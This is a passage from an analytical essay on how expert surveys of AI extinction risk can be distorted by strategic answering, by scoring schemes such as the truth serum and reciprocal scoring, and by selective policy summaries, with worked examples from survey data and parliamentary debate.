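If the share is 40%, the geometric mean of the predictions is 26.2%, and each person who says yes gets an information score of ln(0.40/0.262), or 0.42. If the share is 10%, the geometric mean is 23%, and they get ln(0.10/0.230), or −0.83. A person who believes "yes" therefore expects a score of 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83, or about 0.17, for saying so. The table gives the expected information score in all four cases.

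| Private view | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| No | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both types do best by being honest. Prelec proved that this holds in general if the panel is large enough, everyone starts with the same expectations, people with the same private view draw the same conclusions from it, and everybody else is honest. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) states that there is no known scenario in which the third assumption is reasonable. It is particularly doubtful for AI risk, where two people who both say "yes" may have read different things and know different colleagues.

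Most experiments on the truth serum haven't tested its scoring formula, because organisers usually don't explain it and simply tell respondents that honesty will maximise their score. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it does make answers more accurate. In one experiment, people gave 44% of their earnings when the donations were real. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, or 47% if they had been told that honesty would maximise their score. In another, 40% voted for a donation with real money at stake. Hypothetical support was 81%, and the same assurance reduced it only to 66%. Experts on AI risk are more likely than most people to look up the theorem and find that the assurance is true only if everyone else is honest.

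The closest application to AI risk, a survey of experts on long-term energy prices, produced odd scores. Lehmann notes that experts who predicted a rise in Australian oil prices of 11% to 25%, or of at least 51%, would have scored well, but those who predicted 26% to 50% would have received a negative score. A sensible test of accuracy would not penalise the middle forecast while rewarding those on both sides of it, so the assumptions behind the scores had probably failed.

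In the example, a secret agreement among a tenth of the panel would be enough to make exaggeration score better than honesty. Suppose ten of every hundred panel members believe "no" but agree to say "yes", and nobody's predictions change. "Yes" is then more common than people predicted, so its score rises. Each member of the group now expects a score of 0.18 for saying "yes" and −0.13 for saying "no".

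Publishing earlier results weakens the incentive to answer honestly, even if respondents don't collude. If everyone already knows what share of respondents will give each answer, their predictions match the actual shares. Every answer then has an information score of ln 1, which is zero, so an honest answer scores no higher than a dishonest one.

The payments are also small compared with what an advocate might want to achieve. In the example, someone who believes "no" loses about 0.35 points by saying "yes". At $10 a point, they would give up about $3.50 for a chance to raise the published figure.

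### Peer prediction

In peer prediction, each respondent answers only one question. The analyst uses the answer to estimate how likely a randomly chosen peer is to say yes, then scores that forecast against the peer's answer. This can work with as few as three people, but the analyst has to know in advance what respondents expect of one another and how each respondent's own view changes those expectations.

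With the same panel, the analyst treats a "yes" as a 34% forecast that the peer will say yes, and a "no" as a 22% forecast. If the analyst uses the Brier score and the others are honest, lying adds (0.34 − 0.22)², or 0.0144, to a respondent's expected penalty. At $100 a point, lying lowers the respondent's expected payment by $1.44.

Respondents can reduce their penalties substantially by all saying "no", whatever they believe. When everyone answers honestly, respondents who believe "yes" expect a penalty of 0.22 and those who believe "no" expect 0.17. When everyone says "no", each person's penalty is 0.22², or less than 0.05. Nobody would gain by answering "yes" alone, and respondents could infer from a previously published median below 10% that "no" is the answer to agree on.

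Lehmann describes a 2014 study by Gao and colleagues in which participants repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they told the truth less often than a group that received a flat fee. The set-up made cheating unusually easy. Honest answers also took no effort, so flat pay might do worse on a question that requires research.

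*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) later modified the original scheme so that, in the settings it covers, honesty pays more than every other equilibrium. This isn't always possible if the analyst doesn't know what respondents expect of one another. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that under a large class of schemes, honesty can't pay more than an agreement to swap labels, such as "yes" and "no". Respondents to an AI survey are unlikely to arrange such a swap. An agreement to all give the same alarming or reassuring answer is more plausible, and an advocate might join one even if it cost them money.

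Peer betting, a relative of peer prediction, has done better in early tests. People bet on whether more than a certain share of the others will take the same side. Baillon and colleagues explained the rewards in full, without saying that honesty was the best strategy. Participants worked harder for information than those on flat pay, but less hard than those betting on the true outcome. In a second study, peer betting increased admissions of breaking infectious disease rules by 10%. To get a probability from yes-or-no bets, an organiser would have to repeat the question at many thresholds. Lehmann considers a version with 100 questions about a major crisis caused by AI, and calls it impractical and tiring.

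### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing good forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same.

They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third received prizes at random. Their median scores on a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against real outcomes, and clearly better than random prizes. On a second measure, based on each person's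 full range of forecasts, it did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes.

This is stronger evidence than there is for either of the other schemes, but it comes from conditions that made honest reporting easier to get. The participants were predicting the answers of people they knew to be better forecasters than themselves. Lehmann thinks this gave them more reason to be honest than predicting the answers of equals would have. They also had no evident cause to promote through their answers.

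The effect of a cause can be added to Karger and colleagues' model. A forecaster in the model reports f and loses α(f − truth)² for being wrong and π(f − others' average)² for differing from the rest, where π represents the size of the prize. If the forecaster also gains λ for every point by which their report rises, their best report is

f = (αb + πm)/(α + π) + λ/(2(α + π))

where b is their belief about the risk and m is the average they expect from the others. The last term is the exaggeration, and a bigger prize does reduce it. But a bigger prize also pulls the report towards m.

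Suppose a forecaster believes 20%, expects the others to average 4%, and has α = 1 and λ = 16. They report 28% with no prize, 16% if π is 1, and 10% if π is 3. The larger prize cuts the exaggeration from eight points to two, but the report is then ten points below the belief, whereas with no prize it was eight points above. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that forecasters have no reason to expect the others to disagree with them. The debate on AI risk is so public that its participants know others disagree.

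The 2022 tournament scored people only on their predictions of one another's forecasts. This avoided the pull towards the median, but people then earned nothing for their own long-run forecasts, whether or not they were honest.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not "knave-proof", because friends in different groups could agree on their answers. They suggest hiding who is in which group and using more than two groups. Forecasters might also ignore something they know if they think the other group hasn't heard of it. Large teams should help. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, although it is higher if teammates read the same websites.

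Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method works only if forecasters have no easier way to predict one another than researching the question, and the tournament's published medians now provide an easier way.

### Separating a person's own view from deference

Organisers can ask each respondent for two estimates, their independent impression and their final view after deferring to others. An analyst who wants to weight everyone equally can then pool the independent impressions, so that deference doesn't distort the pooled figure.

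A third question, asking what the respondent expects others to say on average, allows a rough check on whether deference explains the gap between the first two answers. If someone's own impression is 40%, they expect others to average 5%, and their final answer is 15%, deference would explain the difference. It wouldn't explain a final answer of 60%, because an average of 40% and 5% can't be higher than both. The respondent may still have a good reason, such as thinking that the others are biased, so the analyst should ask for one before suspecting misreporting.

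Forecasting researchers already use the third question to correct for information that people have in common. Lehmann reports that the correction improved on a simple average in artificial tasks, but reduced error in college basketball forecasts by only about 1%. The correction also can't fix false answers, and someone who wants to raise the published figure can inflate their own impression as easily as their final view.

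The final view also depends on what people assume about one another's evidence. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, describe a hypothesis with two rivals, all three equally likely at first. One expert has ruled out the first rival and another has ruled out the second, so each honestly gives the hypothesis 50%. Together they know enough to prove it. When an organiser publishes their answers and asks again, they will say 100% if they assume they ruled out different rivals, but stay at 50% if they assume they ruled out the same one. Asking for reasons along with the numbers would show which rival each expert had ruled out.

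### Linking extinction to questions that will resolve

Choice-matching, which Lehmann considers more intuitive than the truth serum, asks respondents to answer a long-run question that can't be scored and to make a short-run forecast that can. Their reward depends partly on their own forecast's score and partly on the average score of everyone who gave the same long-run answer. Respondents should therefore want to be grouped with people whose short-run forecasts they trust.

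Suppose the long-run question is again whether the risk is at least 10%, and the short-run question is whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people by the end of 2028. Worried people say 20% to the second question and sceptics say 5%. A worried person who poses as a sceptic joins a group whose forecast they think is 15 percentage points too low. Under the Brier score, an error of that size adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the group's expected penalty. If the group's score makes up half of the person's reward, lying lowers their expected reward by about 0.011 points.

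That incentive is weak, and it disappears if people don't see the two questions as closely related. Someone who expects AI to seem safe until it suddenly takes control might give the same short-run forecast as a sceptic. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that linked people's willingness to pay for solar panels to their spending on reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought the two would rise together, and up to 25% thought one would fall as the other rose.

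Published forecasts could have the same effect by drawing everyone towards one short-run answer, which would leave no reason to prefer either group. Coordination is also a problem, because if all the sceptics claimed to be worried, they would still be grouped with one another and would lose little.

Organisers can also link the questions without paying anyone, by asking people beforehand how the evidence would change their estimates. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that the deadly event happens by 2028, and puts the risk of extinction at 57% if it does and 27% if it doesn't, which implies 30% overall. If 2028 passes without such an event, their overall estimate should fall to about 27%. A single person who stays at 30% may have learned something else. If a whole camp always raises its estimates after bad news and never lowers them after good news, it is harder to believe that its members'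 original answers were sincere. This check would not detect people who exaggerate consistently, however.

### Groups and individuals

The truth serum, peer prediction and reciprocal scoring don't measure misreporting by themselves. To find out whether one of them changes answers, an organiser would have to use it for a random half of the respondents and pay the others a flat fee. Lehmann argues that flat pay is the right benchmark because simply asking people usually works well enough.

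| Design | What it can reveal about a group | What it can reveal about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Random anonymity | Average effect of being named | Nothing |
| Telling a random half that their answers won't count | Average effect of the wish to move the published figure | Nothing |
| Paying a random half for checkable facts | How far payment narrows the gap between camps | Nothing about extinction |
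| A truth-telling scheme for a random half | Average effect of the scheme | Nothing |
| Separate questions about own view and final view | How much people say they defer | Answers that deference can't explain |
| Forecasts that depend on short-run events | Whether beliefs move as people said they would | Failure to update, which may have an innocent cause |

The randomised designs can't identify an individual misreporter because nobody sees what a person in one half would have said in the other. To estimate how much publication shifts one person's answers, an organiser would have to ask them many questions, randomly choose which answers to publish under their name and which to keep private, and compare each answer with the panel's average. If the person's gap from the average normally varies by about 15 points from question to question, detecting a ten-point shift would take about 35 public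 and 35 private answers. A panel like LEAP could collect that many over time, but the result would be an average over 70 questions and could miss exaggeration on the one about extinction.

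## How policy summaries pass on or enlarge the distortion

Ministers and legislators rarely read the surveys. They get a sentence or two from an adviser, a campaigner or a journalist, who has chosen which survey, question and statistic to quote. That choice can change the figure as much as misreporting does, even if every respondent was honest and every quoted number is correct.

### One question, several headlines

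In both 2022 and 2023, the author survey asked how likely it was that AI able to outperform human workers at every task would be "extremely bad" for humanity, with extinction as the example.

| Result | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share of respondents who gave at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave a probability of zero, and 9% gave at least 50%. A campaigner for regulation could therefore write that nearly half of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. An opponent could write that most of them put it below 10% and a quarter ruled it out. Both would be right. They could even disagree about the trend, because the median stayed the same while the mean fell by more than a third. (The 2023 survey went to authors from six venues instead of two, so the fall may only reflect who answered.)

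*If Anyone Builds It* opens its page of expert opinion with the 48% figure. The page also quotes a statement from 2025, so it could have used the 2023 figure of 38%. That doesn't prove the older number was chosen for effect, since the 2023 survey also produced a higher share, 51%, on one of its extinction questions. In the other direction, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not", based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers.

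The choice of statistic also determines how much misreporting affects the number readers see. In the 100-person example, ten people who said 90% instead of 3% raised the median by 3.5 points and the mean by 8.7. A writer who wants a high number will prefer the mean, which inflated answers raise most. A writer who wants a low number will prefer the geometric mean of odds, which deflated answers lower most. Ten deflated answers cut it to a third of its original value.

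### Shares above a threshold

A figure such as "48% gave at least 10%" depends only on how many people's answers fall on each side of the 10% threshold. Someone whose actual estimate is 10% doesn't change the figure by reporting 99%, but someone whose actual estimate is 9% does change it by reporting 10%.

Because so many answers are round numbers, small shifts near the 10% threshold can greatly change the share of respondents who reach it. In 2023 about a fifth of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote exactly 5%. If a quarter of that group had written 10% instead, the share giving at least 10% would have risen from 38% to 43%, while the mean would have risen by only a quarter of a percentage point.

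The 2022 figure was just short of a majority, which is a more important threshold. If another 2% of respondents (at most about 16 people) had answered 10% instead of 5%, a writer could have reported that a majority of AI researchers saw at least a 10% risk. The median would also have doubled to 10%, while the mean would have risen by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The writer also chooses the threshold, usually after seeing the answers. With the 2022 data, a threshold of "more than zero" gives 75% of respondents, a threshold of 10% gives 48%, and a threshold of 50% gives 9%. A hurried reader may also mistake the share of respondents for the probability and conclude that researchers put the risk of disaster at 48%.

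### Lists of public statements as evidence

A survey counts each respondent once, but a list of public statements includes only people who have said something quotable, and those who speak most often are the easiest to find.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 researchers believe the risk is 50%, and each makes ten public statements a year. The other 950 believe it is 5%, and only one in ten of them makes a statement. A journalist who compiles a list by picking statements at random will draw about 84% of them from the 50 more worried researchers. The average estimate on the list will be about 43%, although the average belief among all the researchers is 7.25% and nobody has misreported. Anyone who wants more influence over the list can give more interviews, which would not add weight to their answer in a survey.

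The page on If Anyone Builds It is selective in another way, because it quotes only people who had signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which excludes sceptics who refused to sign. Nine of the eleven people quoted gave a number or a range. If we treat lower bounds as point estimates and use the midpoints of ranges, their median is 50%, ten times the median in the author survey.

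The page gives the year of each quotation, but a reader who combines the numbers loses that information. Shane Legg's range of 5% to 50% is from 2011. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80% in 2023 and said that the figure had been about 20% two years earlier. The questions differ too. An interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind for the chance of personally being killed by AI before 2100, and the page lists the answer, about 20%, with other people's estimates for humanity.

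### What official documents kept

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written for governments, gives no pooled probability of catastrophe. Its section on loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no easy way to regain it) reports that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". It cites the survey of AI authors and Field's survey only as evidence of this disagreement.

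Its authors did quote pooled forecasts on other subjects. One came from a pilot study of whether AI progress could speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. The median forecast was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. They identified the figures as medians, separated the two groups and called the study a pilot, but left out the number of forecasters and the spread of their answers. They also reported a forecast, labelled a median scenario, that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

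The House of Lords Library, which prepares background papers for members of the British Parliament's upper house, took the same approach to catastrophe in a briefing for a January 2026 debate. It described the likelihood and impact of loss of control as uncertain and reported that experts disagree about when, if ever, loss of control will become a significant risk.

Lord Strasburger did cite probabilities in a second debate later that month, on whether Britain should seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He supported a moratorium, and told the House that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and that reviews of expert opinion suggested a probability of 5% to 20%. *A pause on superintelligent AI* (Lovkush, 2026) reproduces long extracts from the debate.

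| Document | Figure for catastrophe | What it kept | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None | The disagreement and reasons for it | How many experts hold each view |
| House of Lords Library briefing | None | The uncertainty | How many experts hold each view |
| Lord Strasburger's speech | "A majority" at 10% or more; also 5% to 20% | The year of the survey and the threshold | The median, the number of respondents, the quarter who gave zero, and the source of the 5% to 20% |

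If Lord Strasburger meant the question about extremely bad outcomes, "a majority" was wrong, because the share was 48%. That error changed the headline as much as 16 strategic respondents would have. But he may have meant another question. Grace lists medians of 5%, 5% and 10% for the three questions of this kind in 2022. If he meant the one with the 10% median, at least half of the answers were 10% or higher, so "at least half" would have been correct and "a majority" close to it.

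The wording had also changed, since the survey asked about AI that outperforms human workers or about advanced AI in general, not about superintelligence. Grace also warns against shortening the results to a "risk of extinction", because the questions cover other terrible outcomes and some respondents wrote that they had those in mind. The answers don't show how much of the 5% refers to extinction.

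None of the peers in Lovkush's extracts disputed the figures. Those who opposed a moratorium mostly argued that it would be unenforceable or that the United States would block it, and the minister's reply didn't mention probabilities. Because the debate focused on other questions, any error in the figures was unlikely to be corrected.

Leaving numbers out protects readers from some kinds of misreporting. "Some experts consider this implausible and others don't" stays true however much either group exaggerates, as long as both groups exist. But it would also be true whether the sceptics were 5% of experts or 95%, so readers have to guess the split and may assume it is about equal.

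### A forecast about colleagues reported as a probability

Even the people who run a survey can misdescribe its results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of progress, not how likely rapid progress was.

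The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 15% to choose it anyway if it isn't. If that expert believes rapid progress has a 12% chance, their best answer to the institute's question is

0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 15% ≈ 23%

Another expert might expect only half the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happened, and nobody to choose it if it didn't. That expert would give the same answer if they believed the chance of rapid progress was 46%.

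Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected both its report and its online announcement. Both now give 23% as the average expert's forecast of the share of panel members who will choose "rapid". An automatically generated summary below the announcement kept the old wording. The correction also can't establish what the respondents meant, since at least one said they had misread the question, and others probably had too.

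The institute asked in this way so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but they can count the panel's votes. The institute also replied that the mistake, in one of 18 questions, had little effect on its main findings.

The mistake matters more for estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 medians for catastrophe by 2100 were 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A rough calculation that treats all non-rapid progress as slow gives a combined estimate of 3.8% if the chance of rapid progress is 23%, 3.0% if it is 12%, and 5.7% if it is 46%. Replacing the 23% with the experts' real beliefs about rapid progress could therefore raise the combined estimate by about half or lower it by nearly a quarter, even if the two medians stayed the same.

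Summaries can also drop the scenario an estimate depends on. The same survey found that the median expert attributes about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Quoted without the condition, "two-thirds" would sound like an unqualified forecast. It is also a share of the total risk, so readers can't tell from it whether that total is 15% or 1.5%.

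### When a distorted figure changes a decision

Whether an error matters depends on how the decision-maker uses the number. In an expected-loss calculation, the most a government should spend on a safety programme is

spending = p × L × r

where p is the probability of catastrophe, L is the value of avoiding it and r is the share of the risk that the programme would remove. Suppose L is $100 trillion and r is 1%. A pooled probability of 4% justifies spending $40 billion, and a pooled probability of 12% justifies $120 billion.

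| Decision rule | If the pooled figure is 4% | If it is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Spend in proportion to the expected loss | $40 billion | $120 billion |
| Act if the risk is above 1% | Act | Act |
| Act if the risk is above 10% | Don't act | Act |
| Adopt only measures that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible | No change | No change |

A threefold difference can arise without any misreporting. The mean is about three times the median in the 100-person example, and also on the author survey's first extinction question (16.2% and 5%). An official who considers every expert equally likely to be right should use the mean in this formula, even though it is sensitive to inflated reports, because the expected loss rises in proportion to p. If the official used the median instead, a minority's sincere fear of disaster might have no effect.

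The other terms in the formula may be even less certain. None of the main surveys includes a question about how much a particular programme would reduce the risk, and an official who can't say whether that reduction, r, is 0.1% or 10% will be uncertain by a factor of 100 about the right amount to spend.

A single probability also mixes the danger with a guess about how governments will respond. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to p(doom) partly for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think governments could prevent it but won't. The second person's belief is a reason to act, but a reader who mistakes it for the first may give up. A more useful survey would ask for the risk under each of several policies.

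Disputes over the exact figure mostly don't affect people who argue from a low threshold. If someone's threshold is 1%, it makes no difference whether the researchers' figure is 5% or 14%. Lord Strasburger called even a 1% risk "unthinkable" in aviation or the nuclear industry, and *If Anyone Builds It* considers 5% far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar comparison with aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, and reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly treat such estimates as a safety warning.

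Misreports can still change the outcome of a 1% rule when a panel's figure is close to 1%. The median of all the extinction forecasts in the 2022 tournament was about 1%, so a few misreports could have moved it above or below the threshold. The choice of panel would also have decided the outcome, because the AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Officials also disagree on what counts as a high number. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and described that view as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist. Correcting a figure by a few points may not change the mind of a reader who finds 15% reassuring or of one who finds 5% alarming.

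### Whether governments should use the figures at all

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore surveys that simply pool researchers' estimates of existential risk. Their argument starts from legitimacy. A state that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, especially if the restriction burdens some people more than others, as a ban on the open release of AI models would. An official who relies on a probability therefore has to be able to explain where it came from.

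Narayanan and Kapoor see three possible sources for an estimate of extinction risk from AI: past cases, theory and personal judgement. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. People might trust a forecaster's personal judgement if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions, but no such record exists for extinction. Pooling doesn't help much if forecasters share the same biases. Narayanan and Kapoor think that experts' vague fears become precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

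They examine only the reasons why estimates might be too high. They accept that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find these less persuasive and deliberately leave them out. They argue that the burden of proof is on advocates who cite high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom. They would want the same scrutiny of underestimates if anyone used low estimates to argue for restrictions.

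That is a reasonable way to decide who has to defend a number in public, but it can't show which way the pooled figures are wrong. An official who reads only about upward biases will correct the figure downwards, even if downward biases are just as common. Low estimates can also do harm, since a government that relies on one may allow a dangerous system that people never agreed to live with. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

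A product manager at Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, made the same complaint about their use of the word "negligible", which is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. People understand such words very differently. If one person says "one in a million" and another says "10%", they can see how far apart they are and say beforehand how much a major AI-enabled cyberattack would change their minds.

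The product manager's main example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. Metaculus's pooled probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers published contradictory predictions. This shows that a pooled forecast can be useful for an unusual event, but the outcome was known within weeks, so forecasters could expect a false report to be exposed, which forecasters of extinction cannot. The product manager also conceded that the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying the events that might lead to a catastrophe.

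Grace defends asking researchers on more modest grounds. Every AI policy already relies on a guess about the future, so refusing to ask researchers leaves the guessing to whoever makes the decision, who may never state their guess. That person may also have motives to overstate or understate the risk, and nobody can check an unstated estimate for bias.

Grace also asks because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey refutes that claim, and strategic reporting could hardly change that. For almost no researchers to be worried, nearly all of the 48% who gave a probability of at least 10% would have had to exaggerate.

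Grace doesn't recommend acting on the exact numbers, and would rather governments responded by urgently commissioning more careful analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. A government could do both without choosing between 5% and 14%. The disagreement affects policy when a measure is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial, such as a moratorium that would delay medical advances. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject it because there is no justified estimate of the risk, while Grace would still want researchers' rough guesses to count.
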